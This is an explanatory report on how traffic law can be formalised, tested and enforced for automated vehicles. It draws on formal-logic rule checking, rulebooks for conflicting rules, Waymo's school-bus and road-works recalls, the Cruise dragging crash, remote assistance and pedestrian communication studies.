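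If a car moving at the same speed cuts in 10 metres ahead, the ADS can respond after half a second, brake gently at 1 metre per second squared, and restore a safe distance about 1.6 seconds after the cut-in, well within the three seconds the exception allows. But the formula doesn't require the vehicle to act in the meantime, so the vehicle could hold its speed until the time was nearly up and still comply. In traffic where a new car moves in every few seconds, it might never have to keep a safe distance. A second rule has to require the vehicle to start restoring the gap, as UN Regulation No. 157 does.

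### Checking people, and then machines

The Munich group ran its rules on recorded data from more than 2,500 vehicles, and not every human driver complied. A breach in such data may mean that the driver behaved badly, that the formula is stricter than the law, or that the recording is incomplete. For example, highD, a widely used set of German motorway recordings, comes from drones that each filmed about 420 metres of road, so a car doing 108 km/h is in view for 14 seconds. During the first three seconds, the recording may not include a recent cut-in ahead of the car, so the software may report a breach where the exception for recent cut-ins applies.

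A regulator can see from human breaches of a rule how far ordinary driving is from the written law, and so how much a vehicle that obeys it will stand out. The breaches do not show that the rule is wrong, since people also break speed limits.

Others have used formal rules to look for faults in driving software. *LawBreaker* (Yang Sun and colleagues, 2022) expressed Chinese traffic laws in a specification language and searched a simulator for situations in which Baidu's driving software, Apollo, would break them. It found 14 violations, and 173 of its test cases ended in accidents. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024), from Althoff's group, uses formal rules while the vehicle is driving. If a planned path would break one, the software tries to repair the plan instead of starting again, which saves computing time.

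Writing the formulas by hand is slow and takes people who understand both law and logic. *TR2MTL* (Kumar Manas and colleagues, 2024) used a large language model to translate traffic rules into temporal logic and reported high accuracy on a small set of rules. The results were meant to be checked by a person, which matters because a formula can be grammatically correct and still leave out the exception for cut-ins.

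China has gone furthest towards using such rules in official testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) summarises a method from a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, which divides driving into 12 core tasks and sets 398 compliance criteria. Testers apply them in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. An ADS has to follow the same rules as human drivers where those rules concern the driving task. China was already using the work in its Level 3 vehicle pilot when its representative presented it in September 2025. A list of 398 criteria is manageable, so the number of rules is probably not the main obstacle, at least within one country.

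### What resists formalising

Open-ended terms are harder to turn into requirements. California forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the weather, visibility and traffic, and many other laws demand due care. Legislators choose such words because they cannot foresee every case, and they leave courts to apply them afterwards, but a programmer has to apply them in advance. In the earlier example of the parked van, the highest safe speed at a distance of 2 metres was 42 km/h if a hidden pedestrian walked and 15 km/h if she jogged. Either speed could be called reasonable, so a formula for reasonable speed needs an assumption about pedestrians that the statute does not contain and that a court may later reject.

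Local custom is a different problem, because nobody has written it down. In Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes as soon as the light turns green, ahead of the oncoming traffic. The law gives the oncoming traffic priority, but many local drivers let the turning car go first. An ADS turning left can obey the law and wait, but one coming the other way has to allow for the custom, since it may otherwise accelerate into a driver who is relying on it. The vehicle's assumptions about other people should therefore include customs of this kind, even when the vehicle itself should not follow them.

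Some rules assume that the driver has a body. For many years, New York required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. Laws on crashes require the driver to help the injured and give a name and address. Driving manuals recommend eye contact with pedestrians, and police officers direct traffic with their arms. Legislators can repeal a rule about hands on the wheel without losing anything, but most of the other rules serve a purpose that still has to be met. After a crash, for instance, the company operating the vehicle can give a name and address remotely, but someone at the scene has to apply a tourniquet.

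The Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats an automated driving system as meeting that requirement if it complies with the relevant technical and national rules. The amendment allows driverless vehicles in principle, but it does not turn any of the Convention's duties for drivers into requirements a machine can be checked against.

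### A van, a solid line and a cyclist

Rules that are each precise can still conflict. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Luca Arnaboldi and Matthew Daggitt, who work on verifying such rules, wrote in Robohub's *Perfecting self-driving cars* that the phrase "must never" in a highway code causes trouble because a car sometimes has to ignore one rule to follow another.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in an ADS's lane, leaving 1.3 metres free beside the solid centre line. The ADS is 1.9 metres wide, so it cannot pass without crossing the line. Nothing is coming the other way, but parked cars on the far side leave only 2.5 metres beyond the line. A cyclist alongside the ADS is about to ride round the van. German law requires a car overtaking a cyclist in town to leave at least 1.5 metres between them, and there is not enough room for that next to the van.

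The ADS can wait until the van leaves, which might take ten minutes. It can let the cyclist go first and then pass the van at a distance of half a metre. Or it can pass the van immediately, alongside the cyclist and 0.7 metres from her.

Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy designed a method for such choices in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In a rulebook, each rule is a score for how badly a manoeuvre violates it, with zero for full compliance. The engineers then rank the rules by priority. Avoiding collisions would come first, and all three manoeuvres score zero on that if everyone behaves as predicted. The other scores are:

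| Manoeuvre | Shortfall in the cyclist's 1.5 m | Distance over the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 | 0 | 600 s |
| Let the cyclist go first, then pass | 0 | 1.1 m | 8 s |
| Pass at once beside the cyclist | 0.8 m | 2.4 m | 0 |

The software compares manoeuvres on the highest-ranked rule and uses the next one only to break a tie. If the order is cyclist, line, delay, the cyclist rule eliminates passing at once. The line rule then breaks the tie between the other two manoeuvres, and the vehicle waits for ten minutes with a queue behind it. If the order is cyclist, delay, line, the vehicle follows the cyclist round the van. If delay comes first, it squeezes past her. Most people would probably choose the second order, which ranks a traffic law below convenience.

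A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked. If the cyclist comes first but nobody has ranked crossing the line against the delay, the method rules out squeezing past but cannot choose between the other two manoeuvres. This is useful to a regulator because it exposes a decision that somebody still has to make. Software that adds up penalties would hide the same decision in its weights.

Under a strict ranking, however, an ADS that could pass the cyclist only at 1.49 metres would stay behind the van, because the missing centimetre would outweigh any delay. To avoid this, engineers can ignore tiny violations or combine several rules into one weighted score, which Censi and colleagues allow, but both remedies reintroduce numbers that need to be justified.

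One way to justify an order of priority among rules is to ask people. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Bassam Helou and colleagues, 2021) asked annotators which of several ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenarios they preferred. A rulebook with 14 rules, written without reference to the answers, predicted their preferences reasonably well, though models trained on the answers could do somewhat better. The result is encouraging for ordinary driving, but it doesn't show whether the preferred manoeuvre should be lawful, since annotators who never have to cycle past the van may care less about the missing 80 centimetres.

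### Who may permit a breach

Legislators can write exceptions into the law. In Britain, the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle, if necessary and if the road is clear. Following the cyclist round the van would then break no rule, and the same exception would apply to human drivers. This is the cleanest solution where it exists, but "necessary" is another open term. Passing may not be necessary if the van's driver is already walking back with an empty trolley and is about to leave.

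Manufacturers can also decide for themselves when a car may break a traffic law. Tesla's driver assistance software let cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph, as many human drivers do, if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In 2022, after NHTSA raised concerns, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the feature with a software update. The company had in effect suspended a traffic law for its customers without asking the people who cross at those junctions, even if rolling through an empty junction may rarely hurt anyone. Manufacturers also have a commercial interest in giving high priority to avoiding delay.

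Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This gives manufacturers some latitude and is more realistic than the UN's flat requirement. The supervising authority must decide how low is acceptable and whether crossing a line counts the same as running a red light.

Under German law, an autonomous vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must stop safely. It can then suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may approve it. With the double-parked van, the supervisor would look at the camera images and send the vehicle round. An identifiable person is then responsible for the decision, which is an advantage over a ranking fixed months earlier. But each vehicle would have to wait whenever a double-parked van blocked its way, which could happen several times an hour in a city centre.

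A public authority could instead publish its rules in a form that machines can read. The British Act lets ministers require traffic authorities to supply digital information about measures such as speed limits and road closures, and AAMVA's proposed channel for local restrictions would serve a similar purpose. This would answer much of the Alliance's complaint about keeping up with local changes. However, a priority order is harder to publish than a speed limit, because it would have to state openly when a vehicle may break the authority's own traffic laws. In 2018, the Law Commissions asked whether an ADS should ever be allowed to mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. Human drivers do all three and rely on police discretion, so no legislature has needed to give a complete answer.

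For the van, it would be sensible for the legislature to write the exception and for the manufacturer to show that its software applies it only when the road is clear. Leaving unforeseen conflicts to a supervisor, as Germany does, seems safer than relying on the manufacturer's own ranking, at least until the authority has seen enough cases to write a rule.

### Nobody to ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat after it made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because California law at the time provided for charging moving violations to a human driver. Parking tickets go to the vehicle, so a driverless car can still get them. Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, according to The Washington Post.

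Since 1 July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 has allowed the police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but the department controls the company's permit. A 2017 Texas law instead treats the owner of the ADS as the operator under traffic law, and Arizona allows a citation against the owner of a driverless vehicle. Britain's Act protects the person in the vehicle from prosecution for how it drives and lets the regulator fine the company responsible for it or restrict its authorisation.

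A fine that would make a person slow down means little to a company worth billions. More importantly, a software fault affects every vehicle running that software, unlike one driver's bad habit. If each of 2,000 robotaxis makes the same illegal turn once a day, the fleet makes 730,000 a year, of which the police may see a dozen. Correcting the software is the remedy that matters, so a notice of violation is most useful as evidence of a pattern.

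AAMVA proposed a central international database for such patterns. Responses would start with notifying the manufacturer and could escalate to temporary limits on operation. AAMVA also wanted companies to publish their traffic violations. But someone has to detect a violation before it can go into a database, and most happen where no officer is watching.

The vehicle could supply the evidence, since its sensors record the road all the time. The EU's 2022 rules require it to store the start of an intentional lane crossing only if this happens within 30 seconds before certain events, such as a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or an aborted lane change. An ADS that repeatedly crosses solid lines without such an event need not keep a record of any of the crossings. A regulator could ask manufacturers to check their own driving logs against the formal rules and report every breach, with the reason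 for the software's decision. Companies would resist reporting their own offences, and reasonably so if each report led to a fine. Aviation regulators have long faced the same difficulty with pilots' reports of their own mistakes, and many protect the people who report.

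## Scenes the rules do not settle: emergencies, school buses, road works and when to stop

When an American school bus stops, flashes its red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, drivers must stop and wait until the arm goes back in, though drivers on the far side of a divided road are usually exempt. Few traffic rules would be easier to write as a formula, but in the autumn of 2025 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia, in many cases after first slowing down or stopping.

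### School buses

Media reports prompted the federal investigation, which began on 17 October with NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA's later letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), describes the incident. A robotaxi came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it close to children who were getting off, and turned left past the stop arm on the other side.

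In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a number of incidents to a conflict between two reasonable rules. A software feature kept the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and drive on to clear the way. In terms of the rulebooks described earlier, the software had ranked keeping out of the bus's way above the safety of the children getting off it.

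Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped took priority. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this fault. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

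Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update. But at 1.5 passes a week, the district's count of 19 goes back to late August, about three weeks before the faulty release reached most of the fleet. Some of those passes may therefore have had another cause, which the update would not have fixed.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Waymo refused, though it could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Koopman asked how a company should decide whether to keep operating once it has documented proof that its cars are breaking a traffic rule. The pause would have suspended service in one city for about eight hours a day and prevented most encounters with school buses while engineers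 looked for the remaining causes. That seems reasonable when children are at risk and nobody yet knows whether the fix works.

Waymo vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports passes in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and Audacy, a radio company, reported another on 25 March. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and most of the incidents under review happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

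A competent driver would have waited, but many drivers do not. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January and identified only one of them as automated. An ADS that matched average behaviour on that street would also have broken the law.

### Road works

Waymo's trouble with road works also came partly from wrong priorities. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures and their response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where work was going on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software had failed to recognise the works, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

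A competent driver who sees cones ahead slows down and merges early. If a car in the next lane brakes suddenly, the driver may still swerve, but knows that people may be working in the lane behind the cones, even if it looks empty. Waymo's remedy, which covered 3,871 vehicles, improved recognition of road works, gave them higher priority among hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down is a sensible response to doubt because it does little harm if the doubt proves unfounded.

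Freeway service resumed on 25 June, and by autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, drawing on a later filing, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. On 19 November it filed another recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), but it had not yet finished the remedy.

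The department will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. As reported by CBS News, the condition includes no test or pass mark. Waymo presumably believed in June that it met such a condition, so the department should specify how many closures, and what kinds, the cars must handle before they return.

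### Emergency scenes and police officers

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a functional insufficiency, the kind of weakness that ISO 21448 covers, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

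A competent driver who comes across a house fire slows down, looks for whoever is in charge, and either turns round or at least stops where a fire engine can get past. People do this without instructions because they understand what the firefighters are trying to do. A requirement for automated vehicles has to replace that understanding with things a sensor can detect, such as a hose across the road or the width of the gap left for a fire engine.

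The letter contains no such requirement. It names no company and sets no performance standard, as Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, pointed out. Morrison gave developers until the end of the month to present their solutions. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation by mid-July, although it often opens one for similar concerns. NHTSA's consultation on voluntary guidance, opened at the end of July, covers dealings with emergency responders, remote assistance and what a vehicle does after a crash.

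A bill in Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, goes further. It would require a hotline that answers responders within 30 seconds at any hour. Authorities could order vehicles to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and the vehicles would have to comply within two minutes. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum performance standards, and companies that break the rules would face civil penalties.

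The two-minute limit would keep most of a fleet away from a large fire. But at 40 km/h a car covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one several streets away could still reach the scene. Nor can any order go out until somebody has reported the emergency and drawn the boundary. The first cars to arrive, when the confusion is greatest, would still have to rely on their own software.

Police officers directing traffic pose a related problem. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were using hand signals. A Waymo car stopped when an officer told it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A competent driver would know that the order to stop still applied while the officer was out of sight.

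Waymo finished updating its software for this fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On the same day, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break in San Francisco, the paper reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. Nearly all drivers stay back without a sign or hand signal telling them to.

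### "If unsure, stop"

A simple rule for all these scenes would be to stop whenever the software is unsure, and some evidence supports it. Cars should plainly stop before deep water, but Waymo filed a recall in May 2026 because on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

But a stopped car can block an ambulance, and because it has no driver, the crew cannot ask anyone to move it. Morrison told Bloomberg that responders arriving at a scene are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off" (Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*).

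How much disruption such stops cause depends on how often the software meets something it cannot interpret. Suppose that this happens once every 1,000 kilometres, and that each of the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall drives 300 kilometres a day. The fleet then makes about 1,350 unplanned stops a day. If one in a thousand delays an emergency vehicle, that happens more than once a day, even though each car makes an unplanned stop only about twice a week. The distance and rates are invented, but they show why a company that looks only at how often each car stops may miss a problem that a fire chief sees.

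The rule also does not specify when to drive on. Many of the cars stopped correctly for the school buses and for the officer at the junction, but started again too soon. A better requirement would specify what ends the stop. For a school bus, the car would have to detect that the lights are off and the arm is in. For an officer's signal, it would need a new signal or good evidence, beyond losing sight of the officer, that the officer has left.

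A standard should also specify where to stop. A standstill on the hard shoulder, in a live lane or across the doors of a fire station could each count as the UN's mitigated risk condition, but they differ greatly in risk. The standard should rank such places by risk and limit how long a car may remain in the worst of them. It should also allow for cases in which moving to a better place is more dangerous than staying put.

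### After a collision

One of those cases occurred in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to about 11 km/h.

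In its recall filing, Cruise said its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. Pulling over was the usual way to reach a safe state, and it would have been correct if the car had only scraped a door. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some impact and would not have driven on without checking. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash. It estimated that such a crash with a risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary road testing to reveal.

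The draft UN regulation that NHTSA put out for comment turns the same lesson into a general rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation found that the draft's section on collisions requires "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". Late changes before the June vote affected the rules for vehicles that cannot continue, so the adopted wording may differ.

The draft rule would have protected the woman in San Francisco, since the car had stopped before it dragged her. It suits a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 less well. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a child near a primary school. The NTSB found that the child fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries, while the car came to rest in the traffic lane. A remote employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Most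 people would approve of that, but the draft would have kept the car in the lane until an officer arrived, unless a remote employee counts as a road safety agent.

The Alliance objected that the clause seems to assume such agents will be nearby and immediately available, although response times vary greatly across the United States. On a freeway, the wait could be dangerous. An approaching driver doing 105 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 105 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until 80 metres away, and the next lane is full, the driver hits it at about 67 km/h.

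A better rule would keep the car still until somebody has accounted for everyone it may have hit. In Santa Monica, the child was standing on the kerb in view of the cameras, so the car could safely move a short distance. In San Francisco, the car had struck a person who was no longer visible around it, which is the strongest reason not to move. Somebody would have to look carefully before releasing the car, and for a driverless car that will usually be someone in an office.

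### What remote staff can settle

Remote assistance staff look at images from the car's cameras and answer software queries or suggest a path, while the ADS normally does the driving. They can be a great help when a scene is puzzling but stable, such as a street blocked by a delivery van or a crash in which everybody is out of danger.

In Austin on 12 January, a robotaxi stopped for a school bus, and its software sent remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the meantime. According to the NTSB, an employee in Michigan then answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The robotaxi would have avoided this mistake if it had kept waiting.

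If the software sends 10,000 such questions a year, and even 1% of the answers wrongly release the car, the result is 100 illegal passes. A second employee could check each answer, but two people looking at the same poor image will often make the same mistake. It would be safer to let staff hold a car back on their own judgement, but release it only when its cameras also show that the arm is in and the lights are off. Passengers would sometimes wait an extra minute or two unnecessarily, but that delay is justified because wrongly releasing the car could kill a child.

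NHTSA was already looking at this weakness before January. Its information request asked Waymo what criteria its software or remote staff use to decide whether to pass a stopped bus. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that a Senate investigation had also raised concerns about how companies use remote staff. German law also depends on such staff seeing the scene correctly, because a human supervisor must approve any breach of a traffic rule.

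Remote staff also cannot help with anything that happens faster than they can respond, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or an ambulance coming up behind. They are most likely to be overloaded when many cars need them at once, as when a power cut stalled robotaxis in San Francisco.

### Keeping difficult scenes out of the ODD

A company can avoid some of these scenes by narrowing the operational design domain. When Waymo stopped driving on freeways, its cars could no longer enter closed freeway lanes. The Austin school district in effect demanded a narrower domain that excluded school hours. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. These measures are effective, and a regulator can easily check whether a company has kept to them.

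Excluding a scene from the operational design domain (ODD) works when somebody knows in advance where and when it will occur, as with planned road works or school buses that run to a timetable. Nobody can predict where or when a water main will burst, and an ambulance can appear on any public road at any time. Even planned closures may be missing from the map, or the crew may put out the cones an hour early. A car whose ODD excludes road works must therefore still recognise them, so that it can detect when it has left its ODD and stop or turn off safely.

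### Behavioural competencies

For scenes that no ODD can exclude, regulators want the manufacturer to demonstrate specific driving skills, called behavioural competencies. Engineers usually start the list from the ODD. They write down the roads, weather and hours in which the ADS will drive, then everything it may meet there, and then how it should respond to each. A robotaxi in an American city needs entries for school buses, emergency vehicles and officers directing traffic. A lorry that drives only between two motorway depots may not need the school bus entry, but it still needs the other two.

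Waymo had already published such a list in 2017, with 28 entries from research at the University of California and 19 of its own, for a total of 47. One entry was following a police officer's signals. Listing a behaviour is therefore far from having a car that can do it reliably, and the size of that gap depends on what counts as a pass.

For example, the entry for yielding to an ambulance from behind might assume that the ADS is driving at 50 km/h and the ambulance is approaching at 80 km/h. The ADS takes 3 seconds to recognise the siren and another 5 to pull in to the kerb, slowing steadily to a stop. In those 8 seconds, the ADS travels 76 metres and the ambulance 178, so the ambulance has to be at least 102 metres behind when the sound first reaches the microphones. Giving the ambulance driver 2 seconds of clear road ahead raises the distance to about 146 metres. Each further second before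 the ADS starts to slow adds about 8 metres.

An authority could turn this into a test. It would measure how much time the ambulance loses compared with an empty road, and fail any car that costs it more than, say, one second. The conditions would have to vary, however, and the right response varies with them:

| Situation | What a competent driver does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Free space at the kerb | Pulls in and stops | Time the ambulance loses |
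| Parked cars along the kerb | Drives on to the first gap that is long enough | Whether the car takes that gap, and the time lost |
| Cyclist between the car and the kerb | Lets the cyclist get clear before pulling in | Distance from the cyclist, and the time lost |
| First in the queue at a red light | Depends on local law; in Britain, stays behind the line | Whether the car obeys the signal and leaves what room it can |

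The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that behavioural competencies lack a clear method of objective measurement. It argued that the draft UN text does not explain how anyone will assess a competency, what counts as passing or which authority decides. This is a fair description of the draft, and the omission is a serious problem for an American manufacturer, which has to certify its own vehicles. But a competency can still be measured. The ambulance test gives a result measured in seconds, and people can debate the pass mark as they would a stopping distance. As the table also shows, such precision requires a separate expected response for each new situation, and some of these responses depend on local law.

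Morrison wants American tests that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. A fixed list of tests can provide that certainty, but manufacturers will then design for the tests, and a car that passes them all may still fail in a slightly different situation.

The recalls suggest that competencies can interfere with each other. A Waymo car might have passed separate tests for stopping at a school bus and for keeping out of a bus's way, and still have driven past the children when both applied. On the freeway, avoiding other hazards sometimes took priority over staying out of road works. A list of 47 competencies has 1,081 pairs, and ten variations of each pair would make nearly 11,000 tests. A simulator could run that many, but somebody would first have to decide what the car should do in each one.

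A regulator could start with the recall filings, each of which describes a combination of circumstances that a car has already failed to handle on a public road. It could turn them into tests for every manufacturer, such as a school bus about to pull out while its stop arm is still extended, or an officer who disappears behind a lorry after signalling a car to stop. Other companies would then have to show that their software can handle these scenes before their cars encounter them.

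## Being understood by pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers

A car could pass every one of those tests and still cause crashes, because the people around it have to guess what it will do next. Greg McGuire, associate director of the University of Michigan's test laboratory for automated vehicles, told IEEE Spectrum in 2019 that a vehicle has to work "in a way that humans would understand". The magazine mentioned unexpected stops, which get such cars hit from behind, and vehicles that pass a cyclist at a safe but frightening distance.

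### Stops that nobody expects

Suppose an automated car is waiting to turn right onto a busy road. A gap appears and the car moves off, but its software then calculates that the gap is too short and the car stops again. The driver behind has seen the car start, is already looking left for a gap, and rolls into its bumper. She is usually legally at fault because she should have checked, but a human driver in front would probably have kept going or never have started.

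*Traffic Accidents with Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Đorđe Petrović and two colleagues, reports that rear-end collisions made up 64% of crashes involving automated cars in California, compared with 28% for conventional vehicles. A share can rise simply because other kinds of crash become rarer. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes in a given distance, three of them rear-end. If other drivers hit an automated car from behind just as often, but it has only two crashes of other kinds instead of seven, 60% of its crashes are rear-end.

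Crash rates are more informative. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of driving by the company's driverless cars with human benchmarks in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025). They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, and no type of crash that was significantly more common. The cars are therefore probably not hit from behind in serious crashes much more often than human drivers are. But the comparison focused on crashes with injuries or deployed airbags, so it left out most low-speed bumps, which are the crashes that hesitation is most likely to cause.

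A regulator could measure hesitation by counting how often a vehicle brakes harder than, say, 3 metres per second squared when nothing turns out to be in its way, and comparing that rate with human drivers' on the same streets. The standard would have to allow some false alarms, because software that never braked for one would sometimes fail to brake for a person.

### Room for a cyclist

Suppose a 12-metre lorry overtakes a cyclist, travelling 30 km/h faster than she is. Counting the length of the bicycle, the two are side by side for about 1.7 seconds. If she wobbles towards the lorry at 0.3 metres per second, she moves about half a metre in that time. A gap of 0.7 metres would prevent contact, with 20 centimetres to spare, so a rule that only prohibited collisions would allow it. But the cyclist may still be frightened enough to swerve towards the kerb, or to travel by car next time.

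Lawmakers have long expressed comfort in metres. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. In *Motor Vehicles Overtaking Cyclists on Two-Lane Rural Roads* (2017), Carlos Llorca and colleagues had volunteers ride bicycles fitted with sensors to test how well distance captures a cyclist's sense of danger. The riders' sense of risk correlated more closely with a combination of distance, speed and vehicle type than with distance alone.

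A standard could therefore set a minimum gap for overtaking a cyclist, increasing with the vehicle's speed and size, and require the vehicle to wait behind the cyclist when there is no room. This is one of the easier behavioural requirements to test, because the vehicle does not have to predict what the cyclist intends.

### How people settle who goes first

Pedestrians and drivers constantly have to settle who goes first. *An overview of standards and evaluation criteria* (Souman, van Weperen and van Dam, 2021), a review for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, distinguishes explicit from implicit communication. Explicit communication uses signals made for the purpose, such as indicators, flashed headlights and hand gestures. Implicit communication uses the vehicle's own movement. For example, when a driver slows down before a crossing, a pedestrian concludes that the driver has seen her.

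People in traffic rely mostly on movement to understand each other. Yee Mun Lee and colleagues observed 701 encounters at six places in three European countries for *Road Users Rarely Use Explicit Communication When Interacting in Today's Traffic* (2021). Drivers seldom honked or flashed their lights, and both drivers and pedestrians made few hand gestures.

An empty driver's seat may matter less than expected. Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Driver* (2016) by hiding a human driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat. They studied 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported that they saw no driver, yet they dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. The study was small and each encounter was brief, but the car's movement seems to have mattered more than the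 lack of a visible driver.

However, a car's movement is hard to read from the front, where a pedestrian cannot see the brake lights. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 50 metres from a crossing and brakes steadily, at about 2.1 metres per second squared, to stop 5 metres short of it. After one second, it has slowed to 42 km/h but is only about a metre further back than it would have been without braking. From the crossing, it looks about 3% smaller than a car that had kept its speed. After two seconds, the difference is 16%, which is much easier to notice.

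Now suppose the car brakes later, at 5 metres per second squared. It can start braking 24 metres from the crossing and still stop in the same place, but until then it looks exactly like a car that isn't going to stop. A rule about collisions would not distinguish between the two manoeuvres. A rule requiring the car to lose a quarter of its speed by 25 metres from the crossing would, because the first car has slowed to 33 km/h by that point and the second is still travelling at 50 km/h. This rule would delay passengers by a few seconds at each crossing where the car has to yield.

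On motorways, drivers have to guess whether a car is about to change lanes. Souman and colleagues report that the indicator is the most important cue, followed by cues such as strong braking, sideways movement and the car's position within its lane. In December 2021, they could find no published test criteria for any kind of implicit communication. They suggested that drafters begin by defining which cues a vehicle should give and recognise, and in what order.

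### Lamps, text and symbols

Many designers would rather add a signal to the vehicle, such as a lamp, a line of text or a symbol projected onto the road. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), Anees Kaleefathullah and colleagues compared such a signal with the vehicle's movement. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a simulator that projected a street around them. The approaching vehicle gave way at a distance of 33 or 43 metres, or did not give way at all. In some trials, a display lit up when the vehicle was giving way, one second before or after it began to brake.

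People trusted the vehicle more with the display than without it, and those who saw the display before the braking crossed earlier. In two of the trials, the display lit up but the vehicle did not stop. The first time this happened, 21 participants (35%) walked into the road. Some of them might have been more careful on a real street, where they could be injured. But after only a few dozen crossings, they had started to trust the display over the vehicle's movement.

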